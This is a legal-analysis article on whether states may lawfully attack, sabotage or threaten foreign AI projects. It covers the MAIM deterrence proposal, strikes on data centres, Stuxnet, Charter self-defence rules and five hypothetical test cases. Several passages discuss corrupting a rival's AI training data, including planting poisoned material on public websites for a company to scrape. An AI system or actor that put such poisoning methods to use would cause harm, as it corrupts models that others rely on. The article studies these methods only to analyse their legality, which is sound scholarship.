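# International law on preventive force and sabotage against foreign AI programs

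## The proposals to strike AI projects and the law that governs them

International law on preventive force and sabotage against foreign AI programs concerns whether one state may attack, disrupt or threaten an AI project in another. Preventive force is force used against a danger that may develop later, when no attack is imminent. No treaty specifically mentions attacks on AI projects, so lawyers apply general rules from the United Nations Charter of 1945, the unwritten law on how far states may interfere with each other, and the law of armed conflict.

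Some researchers and strategists expect companies or governments to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that it would give its owner overwhelming military power, or escape human control and endanger everyone. A government that shares either fear and sees a rival getting close has a motive to stop the rival's project before it succeeds.

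### Proposals to sabotage or bomb AI projects

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They modeled MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which is supposed to deter it from trying.

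The sabotage would come in steps. The lowest is covert interference with a project. Above that come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, the warehouses of specialised computers on which companies train AI models. At the top are wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay critical of the scheme, points out that this last step changes its character, from making the project fail to punishing the country that runs it. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers warn that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The essay speaks only for its author.)

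MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks. They argue that states will threaten sabotage anyway, and that governments should make the resulting standoff more stable. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy separates the two claims. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put the chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. The figure comes from multiplying three guesses: 70% that China would expect a superintelligent United States to disempower it, 60% that China would then act, and 60% that Washington would back down. Delaney also listed what a state might do, in rising order of severity:

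- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- deniable physical sabotage, for instance by hired criminals
- assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes
- nuclear strikes or high-altitude nuclear detonations

Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Delaney considers cyberattacks between rivals already routine, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside current norms.

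Proposals to bomb data centres predate MAIM. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for an international moratorium on training the most powerful models. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He later said that he meant conventional strikes, not nuclear ones, but that the proposal applied even if the country had nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, treats sabotage as one of several ways the world might go and suggests that a regime of mutual sabotage threats may be the default. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. *An International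 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty also from MIRI, would have its members disrupt forbidden projects if necessary.

These writers have said little about law. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses legal rules for AI agents, but not for states that attack data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) came closer to the legal question in a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They were replying to critics at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who had called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja said the critics were mistaking self-defence for aggression. They argued that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, and that sabotage could be a proportionate response. They conceded that few people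 see it that way yet, but predicted that norms will shift as governments grasp the stakes.

The essay uses legal terms but makes little legal argument. "Act of war" is an old phrase with no role in the Charter's rule on self-defence, where the test is whether an "armed attack" occurs. Two of the essay's statements are also hard to reconcile with a claim of self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja write that under MAIM a state disrupts a project when it perceives an imminent threat, "not in response to an attack", which is where lawyers disagree most about whether self-defence is available. Hendrycks and Khoja also count it as a strength that MAIM can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, but a state relying on self-defence must acknowledge what it did, because the Charter requires it to report its measures to the Security Council.

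Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, had earlier asked in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024) whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data on which China trains its AI. They examined which legal limits would apply to such an operation but did not recommend carrying it out.

### Where international law comes from and who applies it

No world legislature can bind every state. States make international law mainly through treaties, which are written agreements that bind only the states that join them, and through custom. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defines custom in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* as unwritten law "deriving from practice accepted as law". According to the research guide of the Peace Palace Library in The Hague, anyone who claims that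 a customary rule exists has to show that states generally behave in a certain way and that they do so because they believe the law requires or allows it. This belief is called *opinio juris*.

The second requirement matters a great deal for sabotage, because a government does not claim a right to wreck a rival's equipment when it does so in secret and then denies it. Even many such episodes are therefore weak evidence that custom permits them. Victims often keep quiet too. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, was a use of force, but according to Corn and Jensen no state had said so by the time they wrote.

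The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the UN's main court. Its fifteen judges decide disputes between states and give advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* requires the judges to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, with earlier judgments and scholars' writings as secondary aids. UN News (2024) describes the ICJ as the only international court that settles disputes between the UN's 193 members. But it can hear a dispute only if both states have consented in advance, through a treaty, or for the case at hand. Joining the UN does not count as consent. A state that bombs a data centre may therefore never have to defend itself before a judge. Much of the law on force has grown out of governments' public justifications and other governments' reactions to them.

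The Security Council has more power and is a political body. The United Nations Charter gives it primary responsibility for peace and security, and UN members agree to carry out its decisions. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any decision that goes beyond procedure needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five can veto a proposal by voting against it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China, where companies do most of the leading AI work, can therefore each block a resolution against themselves.

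The International Law Commission set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001 in a series of articles. The articles never became a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. A state commits a wrong when conduct that is legally its own breaches one of its obligations. It must then stop the conduct and repair the injury, for example by paying compensation. The acts of its soldiers, spies and officials count as its own, as do those of private people, such as hired hackers, who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A private company's acts do not automatically count as those of the country where it has its offices, which complicates any claim that a company's AI research is an attack by its government. The articles also contain a short list of excuses for otherwise wrongful acts, and a government accused of covert sabotage would probably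 invoke those first.

### What the Charter allows

Any legal analysis of a strike on an AI project starts with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which requires members to refrain from the "threat or use of force" against other states. Force here means armed force by one state against another, including cyber operations with comparable effects. The ban has no exception for good motives. Corn and Jensen list three situations in which force is nonetheless lawful.

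A government may lawfully consent to foreign forces acting on its territory, for instance against an armed group that it can't defeat alone. This could matter if a government lost control of an AI project on its soil and asked for help, but a government that backs the project will not consent.

The Security Council can also authorise force. It must first find, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications (Article 41). If it considers those inadequate, it can authorise military action (Article 42). A "threat to the peace" need not be an attack, or even a breach of law. The Charter therefore provides for preventive force, but it leaves the decision to the Council rather than to any government that feels threatened.

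Self-defence is the only one of the three that a state can invoke on its own judgment. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". Most authorities reserve the term "armed attack" for grave uses of force, so a minor use of force may violate Article 2(4) without giving the victim a right to respond with force. Customary law also requires defensive force to be necessary and proportionate. The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and its right to self-defence lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

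Almost all of the debate about AI strikes depends on how one reads the word "occurs" in Article 51. Corn and Jensen write, as many lawyers do, that a state may also defend itself against an imminent attack. The text of Article 51 does not mention this right, which is called anticipatory self-defence. Preventive force goes further, because no attack is under way or about to begin. MAIM's defenders would have to show that a rival's superintelligence project is itself an imminent armed attack, or persuade other states to change the rule.

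An act that involves no force can still be unlawful. International law also prohibits states from intervening by coercion in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, and many governments hold that cyber operations can violate a state's sovereignty even without coercion. Quiet sabotage is more likely to raise questions about intervention and sovereignty than about force.

### Starting a fight and conducting it

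The Charter's rules on whether a state may resort to force are known as the *jus ad bellum*. A separate body of rules, the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight: which people and buildings they may target, how much harm to civilians is excessive, and what precautions an attacker must take. These rules bind both sides equally, whoever started the conflict.

On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli attacks on Iran began a war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (2026) addresses only whether the buildings were lawful targets, not whether Iran had any right to use force against the Emirates. Whether they were lawful targets depends largely on whether armed forces were using them or were going to. The two questions are separate because a state acting in lawful self-defence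 can still commit a crime by bombing the wrong building, and hitting only military targets does not make a war of aggression lawful.

The law of armed conflict applies once one state engages in hostilities against another, even without a declaration of war, so a missile fired in peacetime can trigger it. The attacker must then comply with both this law and the law on when states may use force. Choosing a lawful target does not make an attack legal if the state had no right to attack.

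### Five test cases

The following sections apply each legal concept to the same five hypothetical acts. All of them involve state A and state B, two UN members at peace with each other. A private company is training a very advanced AI model in a large data centre on B's territory. B's government supports the project and hopes for military benefits later, but its armed forces do not use the data centre. A's intelligence services believe that the company could reach superintelligence within about a year. A's leaders fear that B would then dominate them, or that B would lose control of the system. B has not attacked or threatened anyone, and no treaty limits its AI research. B has not consented to any of A's acts, and the Security Council has not authorised them.

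1. The missile case. A fires conventional missiles at the data centre and destroys it. Several technicians on the night shift die. Hospitals and banks that rented computing power in the same building lose service for days. A announces that it carried out the strike and calls it self-defence.

2. The malware case. A's cyber forces introduce malware that physically wrecks the data centre's power and cooling equipment. Nobody is hurt, but the site stays out of operation for months while the company waits for replacements. A denies any involvement.

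3. The corruption case. A's intelligence service secretly interferes with the training run, so that the finished model performs far worse than it should. No equipment breaks and no service stops. The company loses months of work and a great deal of money, and for a long time it believes that its own engineers made a mistake.

4. The ultimatum case. A's president declares in a speech that A will strike any project, in any country, that hands AI research over entirely to AI systems. (Hendrycks and Khoja give this as an example of a line worth enforcing.) B's company is close to that point. A moves no forces, and no strike follows.

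5. The engineer case. A's agents enter B and kill the engineer who leads the project, a civilian employee of the company with no military role. They damage nothing else. A neither confirms nor denies that it was responsible.

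## Force, intervention and sovereignty: which attacks on an AI facility break the law

In all three cases, state A delays the same AI project in state B, but the missile strike is plainly a use of force, the malware very probably is, and the corrupted training run probably isn't. The distinction matters because a state can justify force only by consent, self-defence or a Security Council decision, while it has other possible excuses for a lesser breach. An act short of force may still be a prohibited intervention, and most governments that have taken a position think it can also breach B's sovereignty.

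### What counts as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force but does not define it. The governments that drafted the Charter in 1945 rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, according to *Use of force*, part of an online collection of governments' legal positions from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Economic pressure is therefore not force. Article 2(4) covers bombing a data centre but not cutting off a rival's supply of AI chips, even though the cutoff could set the rival's industry back further than the loss of one data centre.

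The International Court of Justice read the ban somewhat more broadly in 1986, after Nicaragua sued the United States for backing the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court found that arming and training the rebels was itself a use of force by the United States. It found that merely giving them money was not a use of force, but was an unlawful intervention. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court stated that the Charter's rules apply to "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". Code can therefore be a means of force too. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of official positions, found no state that disputes this.

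A's missiles destroy a building and kill people, which is force under every definition that governments use. A private company owns the building, but that makes no difference because it stands on B's territory. If A says it acted in self-defence, it is claiming that its force was lawful, and it would have to establish that separately.

### When a cyber operation counts as force

The malware case is harder because A sends code instead of explosives. The most influential guide is the Tallinn Manual, which legal experts wrote for the CCDCOE after cyberattacks, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia in 2007. The first edition appeared in 2013 and the second, Tallinn Manual 2.0, in 2017. Neither edition binds any state, but many governments have borrowed from them.

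The Tallinn Manual experts concluded that a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Scale means how much harm the operation does, and effects means what kind. The phrase comes from the Nicaragua judgment, where the International Court of Justice used it to identify an armed attack, which is graver and triggers the right of self-defence. Every armed attack is also a use of force, so the experts thought the same approach could work for both. Michael Schmitt and Pakkam report that no state has objected to the test and that a growing number have adopted it, though Schmitt edited both editions of the manual and is not a neutral judge of its success.

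The comparison is easy when code breaks machines or kills people. For less obvious cases, the experts listed factors that they expected governments to weigh, including:

- **Severity:** how much death, injury or destruction the operation causes.
- **Immediacy:** how soon the effects appear. As the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* explains, quick effects leave governments less opportunity to respond in other ways.
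- **Directness:** how few steps separate the operation from the harm.
- **Invasiveness:** how far the operation penetrates protected systems.
- **Measurability:** how easily the victim can identify and count the damage.
- **Military character:** whether armed forces are involved.
- **State involvement:** how closely a government directs the operation.
- **Presumptive legality:** whether the act resembles things that states may normally do, such as imposing economic sanctions.

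Severity is the only factor that can settle the matter alone. The Dutch government endorses the list of factors but stresses that they are not binding legal criteria. Governments tend to choose the factors they like and add their own. *Elements of Use of Force* is stricter about directness, arguing that an act is force only if it has a sufficiently direct physical effect on people or objects.

Governments disagree most about operations that disable equipment without damaging it. The African Union (2024) has adopted a common position for its 55 members, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's view in *National position of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The other positions here come from the CCDCOE collection.

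| Government | Can a cyber operation be force if it causes no physical damage? |
|---|---|
| France (2019) | Possibly, depending on who launched it, how deep the intrusion went, what it did or aimed to do, and the target |
| Netherlands (2019) | Possibly, if the financial or economic impact is very serious |
| Norway (2021) | Possibly, if it severely disrupts the state, for example by sabotaging power grids, telecommunications or banks |
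| Ireland (2023) | Yes, for instance if it significantly impairs critical infrastructure |
| African Union (2024) | Possibly, if it permanently disables critical infrastructure or civilian objects |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Gives no direct answer; looks for effects the same as or similar to those of conventional weapons |
| United States (2021) | Gives no direct answer; emphasises death, injury and damage to property, along with context, target and intent |
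| China (2021) | Sets no threshold; urges "prudence" in applying the law on force to cyberspace |

These differences would be decisive if A's malware left the cooling equipment intact but locked the control software, so that undamaged machines stood idle for months. Irish officials could call that force if the data centre counted as critical infrastructure. American officials probably would not, because they look for the kind of damage a bomb does. Italy has called the question controversial, while acknowledging that an attacker can now interrupt essential services without breaking anything. According to the CCDCOE, as of 2022 no victim of a non-destructive attack on critical infrastructure had called it a use of force, so B would have little precedent to cite.

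### Stuxnet and the malware case

Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, is the well-documented operation closest to the malware case. An account reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) attributes the worm to the United States and Israel. The operation, code-named Olympic Games, began under President George W. Bush, and Barack Obama accelerated it. By this account, the last in a series of attacks temporarily knocked out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges Iran was running. Angle Journal's *Preventing State Conflict in Cyberspace* (2012) gives a similar figure, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, of 984 centrifuges that went offline between June 2009 and June 2010. The dates don't quite match, since the casebook account puts the last attack a few weeks after the worm became public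 in the summer of 2010. Iran first denied that the worm had affected its nuclear plant, but in November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that the country's enemies had had some success.

Many lawyers readily called Stuxnet a use of force. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the Tallinn experts were unanimous on this, though they split over whether the damage was severe enough for an armed attack. Buchan, in *Cyber Attacks*, and Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* (2013) also concluded that Stuxnet violated Article 2(4). Fidler (2013) considered the means, effects, gravity, duration, intent and context, and found a plausible case that it was an illegal use of force, an armed attack and even an act of aggression. He gave weight to the worm's design, which was meant to destroy particular machines at one site.

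Governments said much less. Brazil observed in 2021 that no state was known to have called any cyberattack a breach of the ban on force. This silence could mean that governments don't consider such sabotage to be force. It could also reflect embarrassment, since Iran at first denied the damage.

The attackers did not defend Stuxnet as lawful either. Kurosaki (2026) notes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that, under the Nicaragua judgment, a breach leaves the rule intact if nobody claims it as a right. A 2020 declaration by Iran's armed forces would help a victim like B. It treats cyber operations that cause widespread and grave material damage as uses of force, and applies the ban on force to privately owned vital infrastructure too.

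In the malware case, A has very probably used force. Its code wrecks power and cooling equipment and closes a large site for months. A bomb could do the same kind of physical damage, so the operation meets the test on which governments come closest to agreeing. Most of the Tallinn factors support the same conclusion: A's own cyber forces carried out the operation, they penetrated an industrial control system, and B can count the broken machines. The damage is not trivial, so the argument some lawyers make that trivial damage falls below Article 2(4) does not apply. A's denial makes the case harder to prove but does not affect whether the act was lawful.

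### Intervention: coercion over a state's own choices

In the Nicaragua case, the Court also defined prohibited intervention as coercive interference in matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. Criticism, persuasion and ordinary diplomacy are not coercive.

A government's AI policy fits the first element fairly well. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asserts that all countries have the right to choose their own path in developing AI. It is less clear that one company's project is a matter for the state. Costa Rica's position, in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, covers choices carried out by private bodies as well as public ones. Chatham House, a British policy institute, took a narrower view of the 2014 hack of the Sands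 Casino in the United States, which investigators suspected Iran of carrying out. The hackers wiped hard drives and permanently erased a vast amount of data. The US government did not call the hack a breach of international law, and Chatham House agrees that it was neither an intervention nor a violation of sovereignty, because it lacked the necessary state-to-state relationship.

The AI project in the test cases differs from a casino because B's government supports it and hopes for military benefits from it. Sabotaging the project therefore also frustrates a government policy. B's claim would be weaker if the government merely tolerated the company.

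Coercion is the harder element, because governments define it differently. Austria and Estonia define it as forcing a state to act, or refrain from acting, against its will. Australia's definition also covers conduct that effectively deprives a state of the ability to control or govern inherently sovereign matters. The African Union goes further still, defining coercion as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, even if the target keeps some freedom of choice or the attempt fails.

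This difference matters when the attack is secret. If A openly disrupted B's data centres until B agreed to stop its AI research, all these definitions would cover it. In the corruption case, A makes no demand and B doesn't know about the attack. B's government keeps making the same decisions, so on the Austrian view A has not compelled it to do anything. On the Australian view, B could argue that it has lost control over whether its policy works, but it would still have to show that training a company's model is an inherently sovereign matter. Kurosaki thinks that covert data poisoning falls outside even the broad British version of the rule, because the victim remains free to choose its policy. Buchan argues that cyberattacks without physical damage can be unlawful intervention, but his example is the 2007 campaign against Estonia, which was obvious to the Estonians.

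### Whether sovereignty is itself a rule

B may have the simpler complaint that A's agents entered computers on B's territory without permission. Governments agree that states are sovereign over their territory, but disagree about whether a cyber operation that involves neither force nor coercion can be unlawful just because it violates that sovereignty.

Kurosaki sorts states' views on when a cyber operation violates sovereignty into three camps. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by a foreign state as a violation, even if it does no harm. Most Western governments, along with the Tallinn Manual 2.0, accept that sovereignty is a rule but require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions for a violation. The United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself.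 China's 2021 position is close to the first camp because it lists "unauthorized penetration" of another state's networks among the acts that may be wrongful. Kurosaki notes that foreign governments widely regard China as one of the most prolific intruders into other states' networks.

These positions follow national interests quite closely. A strict rule would make many operations by British and American intelligence agencies unlawful. Most African states have been hacked far more often than they have hacked others, and the African Union warns that a minimum-harm requirement would in practice favour the most powerful states. *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024) defends the strict rule. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, an article by the director of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 project, calls the manual's sovereignty rule the most significant red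 line between lawful and wrongful cyber operations.

AI gives the reluctant governments a reason to reconsider. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) suggests that such labels may affect how international obligations apply. But if a foreign service quietly broke into one of those data centres, Britain could not, under its own legal position, claim a violation of its sovereignty. Kurosaki expects customary law to move towards the French and African view. The evidence is strong for some kind of sovereignty rule but weaker for one that applies even without harm, because several states with powerful cyber forces have not accepted that version, and custom does not depend on a simple count of governments.

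### Why spying gets different treatment

A spy who copies an AI model may break into the same computers as a saboteur who corrupts it. On the traditional view, international law does not prohibit espionage as such, though a spy's methods may break other rules. In 2015 hackers took background-check records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. A former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work", even though American officials suspected China.

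Stealing model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves, leaves the owner's copy working normally. Kurosaki explains that a rule requiring damage or loss of function therefore does not cover the theft, even though the thief gains the capability. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law (2024)* rejects the claim that cyber espionage is lawful if it causes no harm, relying on the African Union's statement. On that view, a state violates sovereignty by targeting data on servers in another state's territory, whatever the effects. Austria has taken a similar position on industrial cyber espionage.

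Any tolerance for spying does not automatically extend to sabotage. Governments that require harm before they find a violation of sovereignty can excuse spying that changes nothing, but they have much less reason to excuse sabotage that makes a system fail.

### Corn and Jensen's case for sabotaging training data

The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that the United States could sabotage some Chinese AI development without breaking any rule of international law. Their main example is data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. Kurosaki cites researchers who showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets used to train major AI models for as little as $60.

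Corn and Jensen concede that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, and that it is usually not a prohibited intervention either. The United States therefore could not plead self-defence, and it would usually have no earlier wrongful act by China to respond to. Its sabotage would have to be lawful without those justifications. They give three reasons why it might be: data poisoning is unlikely to amount to force, it is coercive only if the attacker intends a coercive outcome, and no rule makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself. In their full chapter, they also consider state sovereignty and reach the same conclusion.

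The claim about force is the strongest. France, the Netherlands and Norway accept that an operation may amount to force without physical damage, but they have in mind military systems, very serious economic harm or severe disruption to a state. One company's wasted training run falls far short of that. But Australia also considers indirect consequences that a state could reasonably expect. If a poisoned model later controlled hospital equipment and patients died, Australian lawyers could well call the operation force. This risk is greater for an attacker who plants a hidden fault than for one who makes a model too poor to use.

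Their argument about intervention is more doubtful. Corn and Jensen say that corrupting data may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or take away a protected prerogative. But the purpose they describe is to impede China's progress in AI, and China has a public strategy to lead the field by 2030. It is hard to argue that an operation meant to make this strategy fail leaves China's choices alone, at least under the African Union's definition. The argument is stronger under Austria's definition, since China could keep its policy and only get worse results from it. Corn and Jensen accept that some operations would be coercive and that there is very little state practice on the question.

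The claim that no rule forbids sabotage as such is disputed on grounds of sovereignty. China, the proposed target, says that unauthorised penetration can itself be wrongful, and France and the African Union agree. Under the Tallinn approach, the result would depend on whether a corrupted model has lost functionality. Kurosaki calls this contestable when the fault is hidden, because nobody can demonstrate the impairment until it appears, perhaps years later. Only Britain's position clearly supports Corn and Jensen on this point. If they are right, the law allows China to corrupt American training data on the same terms.

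AI companies collect much of their training data from public websites, so A could avoid part of this objection by planting corrupted material on sites in its own territory and waiting for B's company to download it. A would not enter a computer in B, so a ban on unauthorised access would not cover the operation. B would have to rely on the effects in its territory or on coercion, and both arguments are uncertain.

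In the corruption case, A interferes with the training run. Assuming that its agents entered the company's systems to do so, they breached B's sovereignty on the Chinese, French and African view. They probably also breached it on the view of Ireland, which counts impaired function and interference with data as possible violations, whoever owns the infrastructure. B has a stronger claim under the Tallinn approach than the victim of a hidden fault, because B's finished model performs measurably worse. Britain would see no breach of sovereignty. Whether A intervened unlawfully depends on the definition of coercion, and the operation is probably not a use of force. B has a better argument that the operation was unlawful than A has that it was lawful, but not every major cyber power accepts the rule B would rely on.

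### When the data centre stands in a third state

American companies also run data centres abroad. Suppose that A attacks one in state C, where an American company is training its model. A missile attack would be a use of force against C, because it would hit C's territory. Territory also matters in the law of armed conflict. Just Security concluded that Iran's 2026 bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which hit Amazon data centres, began an armed conflict between Iran and those two states, even though Amazon is an American company.

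American ownership would not by itself make the strike an attack on the United States. In *Oil Platforms* (Iran v. United States, 2003), the International Court of Justice took a similar approach to ships, holding that an attack on a vessel that did not fly the American flag was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned the vessel.

The United States might still have a claim of its own. If A struck the site to force a change in American AI policy, it could be intervening in American affairs while using force against C. The African Union also considers that a cyber operation against infrastructure in one state may breach another state's sovereignty if it impairs systems in that other state. If A's malware disabled the site in C and cut off computing services to American hospitals, the United States could say that A had violated its sovereignty as well as C's, but it would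 have to endorse a rule that it has so far avoided accepting.

If C's government consented to A disabling the data centre, A would not breach C's rights as long as it stayed within the terms of that consent. But C could not give up any separate claim that belonged to the United States.

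## Self-defence before an attack: armed attack, imminence and the Caroline standard

In the missile case, A announces that it destroyed B's data centre in self-defence. B had not attacked anyone, so A is claiming a right to strike first. Lawyers disagree about whether that right exists and, if so, how early it begins. Most of them start from the 1837 raid on the steamboat Caroline.

### The Caroline, 1837

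After leading a failed rebellion against British rule in what is now Ontario, William Lyon Mackenzie regrouped with his followers on Navy Island in the Niagara River and chartered an American steamer, the *Caroline*, to bring them supplies. On 29 December, according to Brock University Library's *The Caroline Affair*, a Royal Navy commander led Canadian militia to the boat at Fort Schlosser, on the American shore. They killed an American in a short fight, set the boat on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls.

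John Forsyth, the American secretary of state, demanded an explanation of the "outrage". Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied that the boat was piratical and the raiders had acted in self-defence, according to Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*. The quarrel revived in 1840, when New York arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, over the raid. Forsyth's successor, Daniel Webster, told Fox in April 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Britain would also have to show that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". In 1842 a new British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted Webster's standard, insisted that the raid met it, and regretted that Britain had not apologised sooner, and Webster let the matter drop.

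The two governments agreed on a rule but not on whether Britain had obeyed it. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, reports that opinion at the time often divided along national lines. It quotes a historian who thought the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements.

The facts of the *Caroline* are a poor fit for acting before an attack, although lawyers often cite it as authority for doing so. The rebels on Navy Island were already firing at the Canadian shore, so the raiders were cutting a supply line in a fight that had begun. The raiders feared private rebels, not the American army. International law did not generally forbid war in 1837, so Webster was not interpreting anything like Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Nuremberg judges gave his formula new weight in 1946, when they quoted it in rejecting Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.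 *Docking the Caroline* (Green, 2006) concludes that the formula is not itself today's customary law but remains a very useful tool for understanding it.

The Caroline incident could help A somewhat, since the raiders acted on foreign soil against private people whom the local government had not stopped. But A's claim would fail Webster's test, because a government that expects a rival's breakthrough in about a year has a choice of means and plenty of time to deliberate.

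### What counts as an armed attack

Article 51 allows self-defence only against an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice, in the Nicaragua case, distinguished from lesser uses of force by its "scale and effects". Sending armed bands over a border can be an armed attack if it does as much harm as a serious assault by regular troops. Supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack, so the court rejected the American argument that Nicaragua's arming of rebels in El Salvador entitled the United States to help El Salvador defend itself.

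The Court applied the rule strictly in *Oil Platforms* (2003). American forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The judges found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either incident. They did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack.

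*Armed Activities* (2005) comes closest to A's argument. Uganda had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where rebels who attacked Uganda had their bases. The Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was behind the attacks, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. The Court added that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect its perceived wider security interests, and that a worried state can go to the Security Council instead. The judges did not decide in this case or the Nicaragua case whether a state may act against an imminent attack, because neither case required them to.

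The United States treats "use of force" and "armed attack" as the same thing in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) notes. This gives the United States more freedom to respond to small attacks, but weakens its position when it commits sabotage. If American malware wrecked the cooling system of a Chinese data centre, the American reading would allow China to reply with force, while the Court's might not.

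### How early self-defence begins

The narrowest view follows the words of Article 51, "if an armed attack occurs". Michael Schmitt, the editor of the Tallinn Manual, concedes in Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025) that this is what the drafters had in mind. He quotes the legal scholar Thomas Franck, who wrote that they "deliberately closed the door" on anticipatory self-defence. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly African, Asian and Latin American states, declared in 2019 that Article 51 is "restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". Still, the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, the best-known defender of this narrow view, allowed "interceptive" self-defence against an attack that the enemy has launched but that has not yet done harm.

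Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that has not begun but is imminent in time. Schmitt calls this right relatively well accepted, while Roscini says it remains debated. Roscini argues that if the right exists, states must read it very strictly, so that it covers only an attack that is unavoidable and so close that no time remains to try anything but force. *A More Secure World*, a 2004 report by a panel of experts that advised the UN Secretary-General, endorsed such a right. Under the report's version, a state could take military action if the threatened attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it, and the response is proportionate.

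The loosest of the serious contenders is the last-window test. Its supporters argue that a state facing a terrorist group or a hidden nuclear weapon may never see an attack coming, so closeness in time is the wrong measure. Schmitt proposed a version in 2003 and restated it in Articles of War's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). On his account a state may strike first if three conditions hold:

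- the adversary has the capability to mount an armed attack
- it has irrevocably committed itself to doing so
- the defender must act now or lose its last chance to defend itself effectively

If any of the three is missing, Schmitt calls the strike preventive and unlawful.

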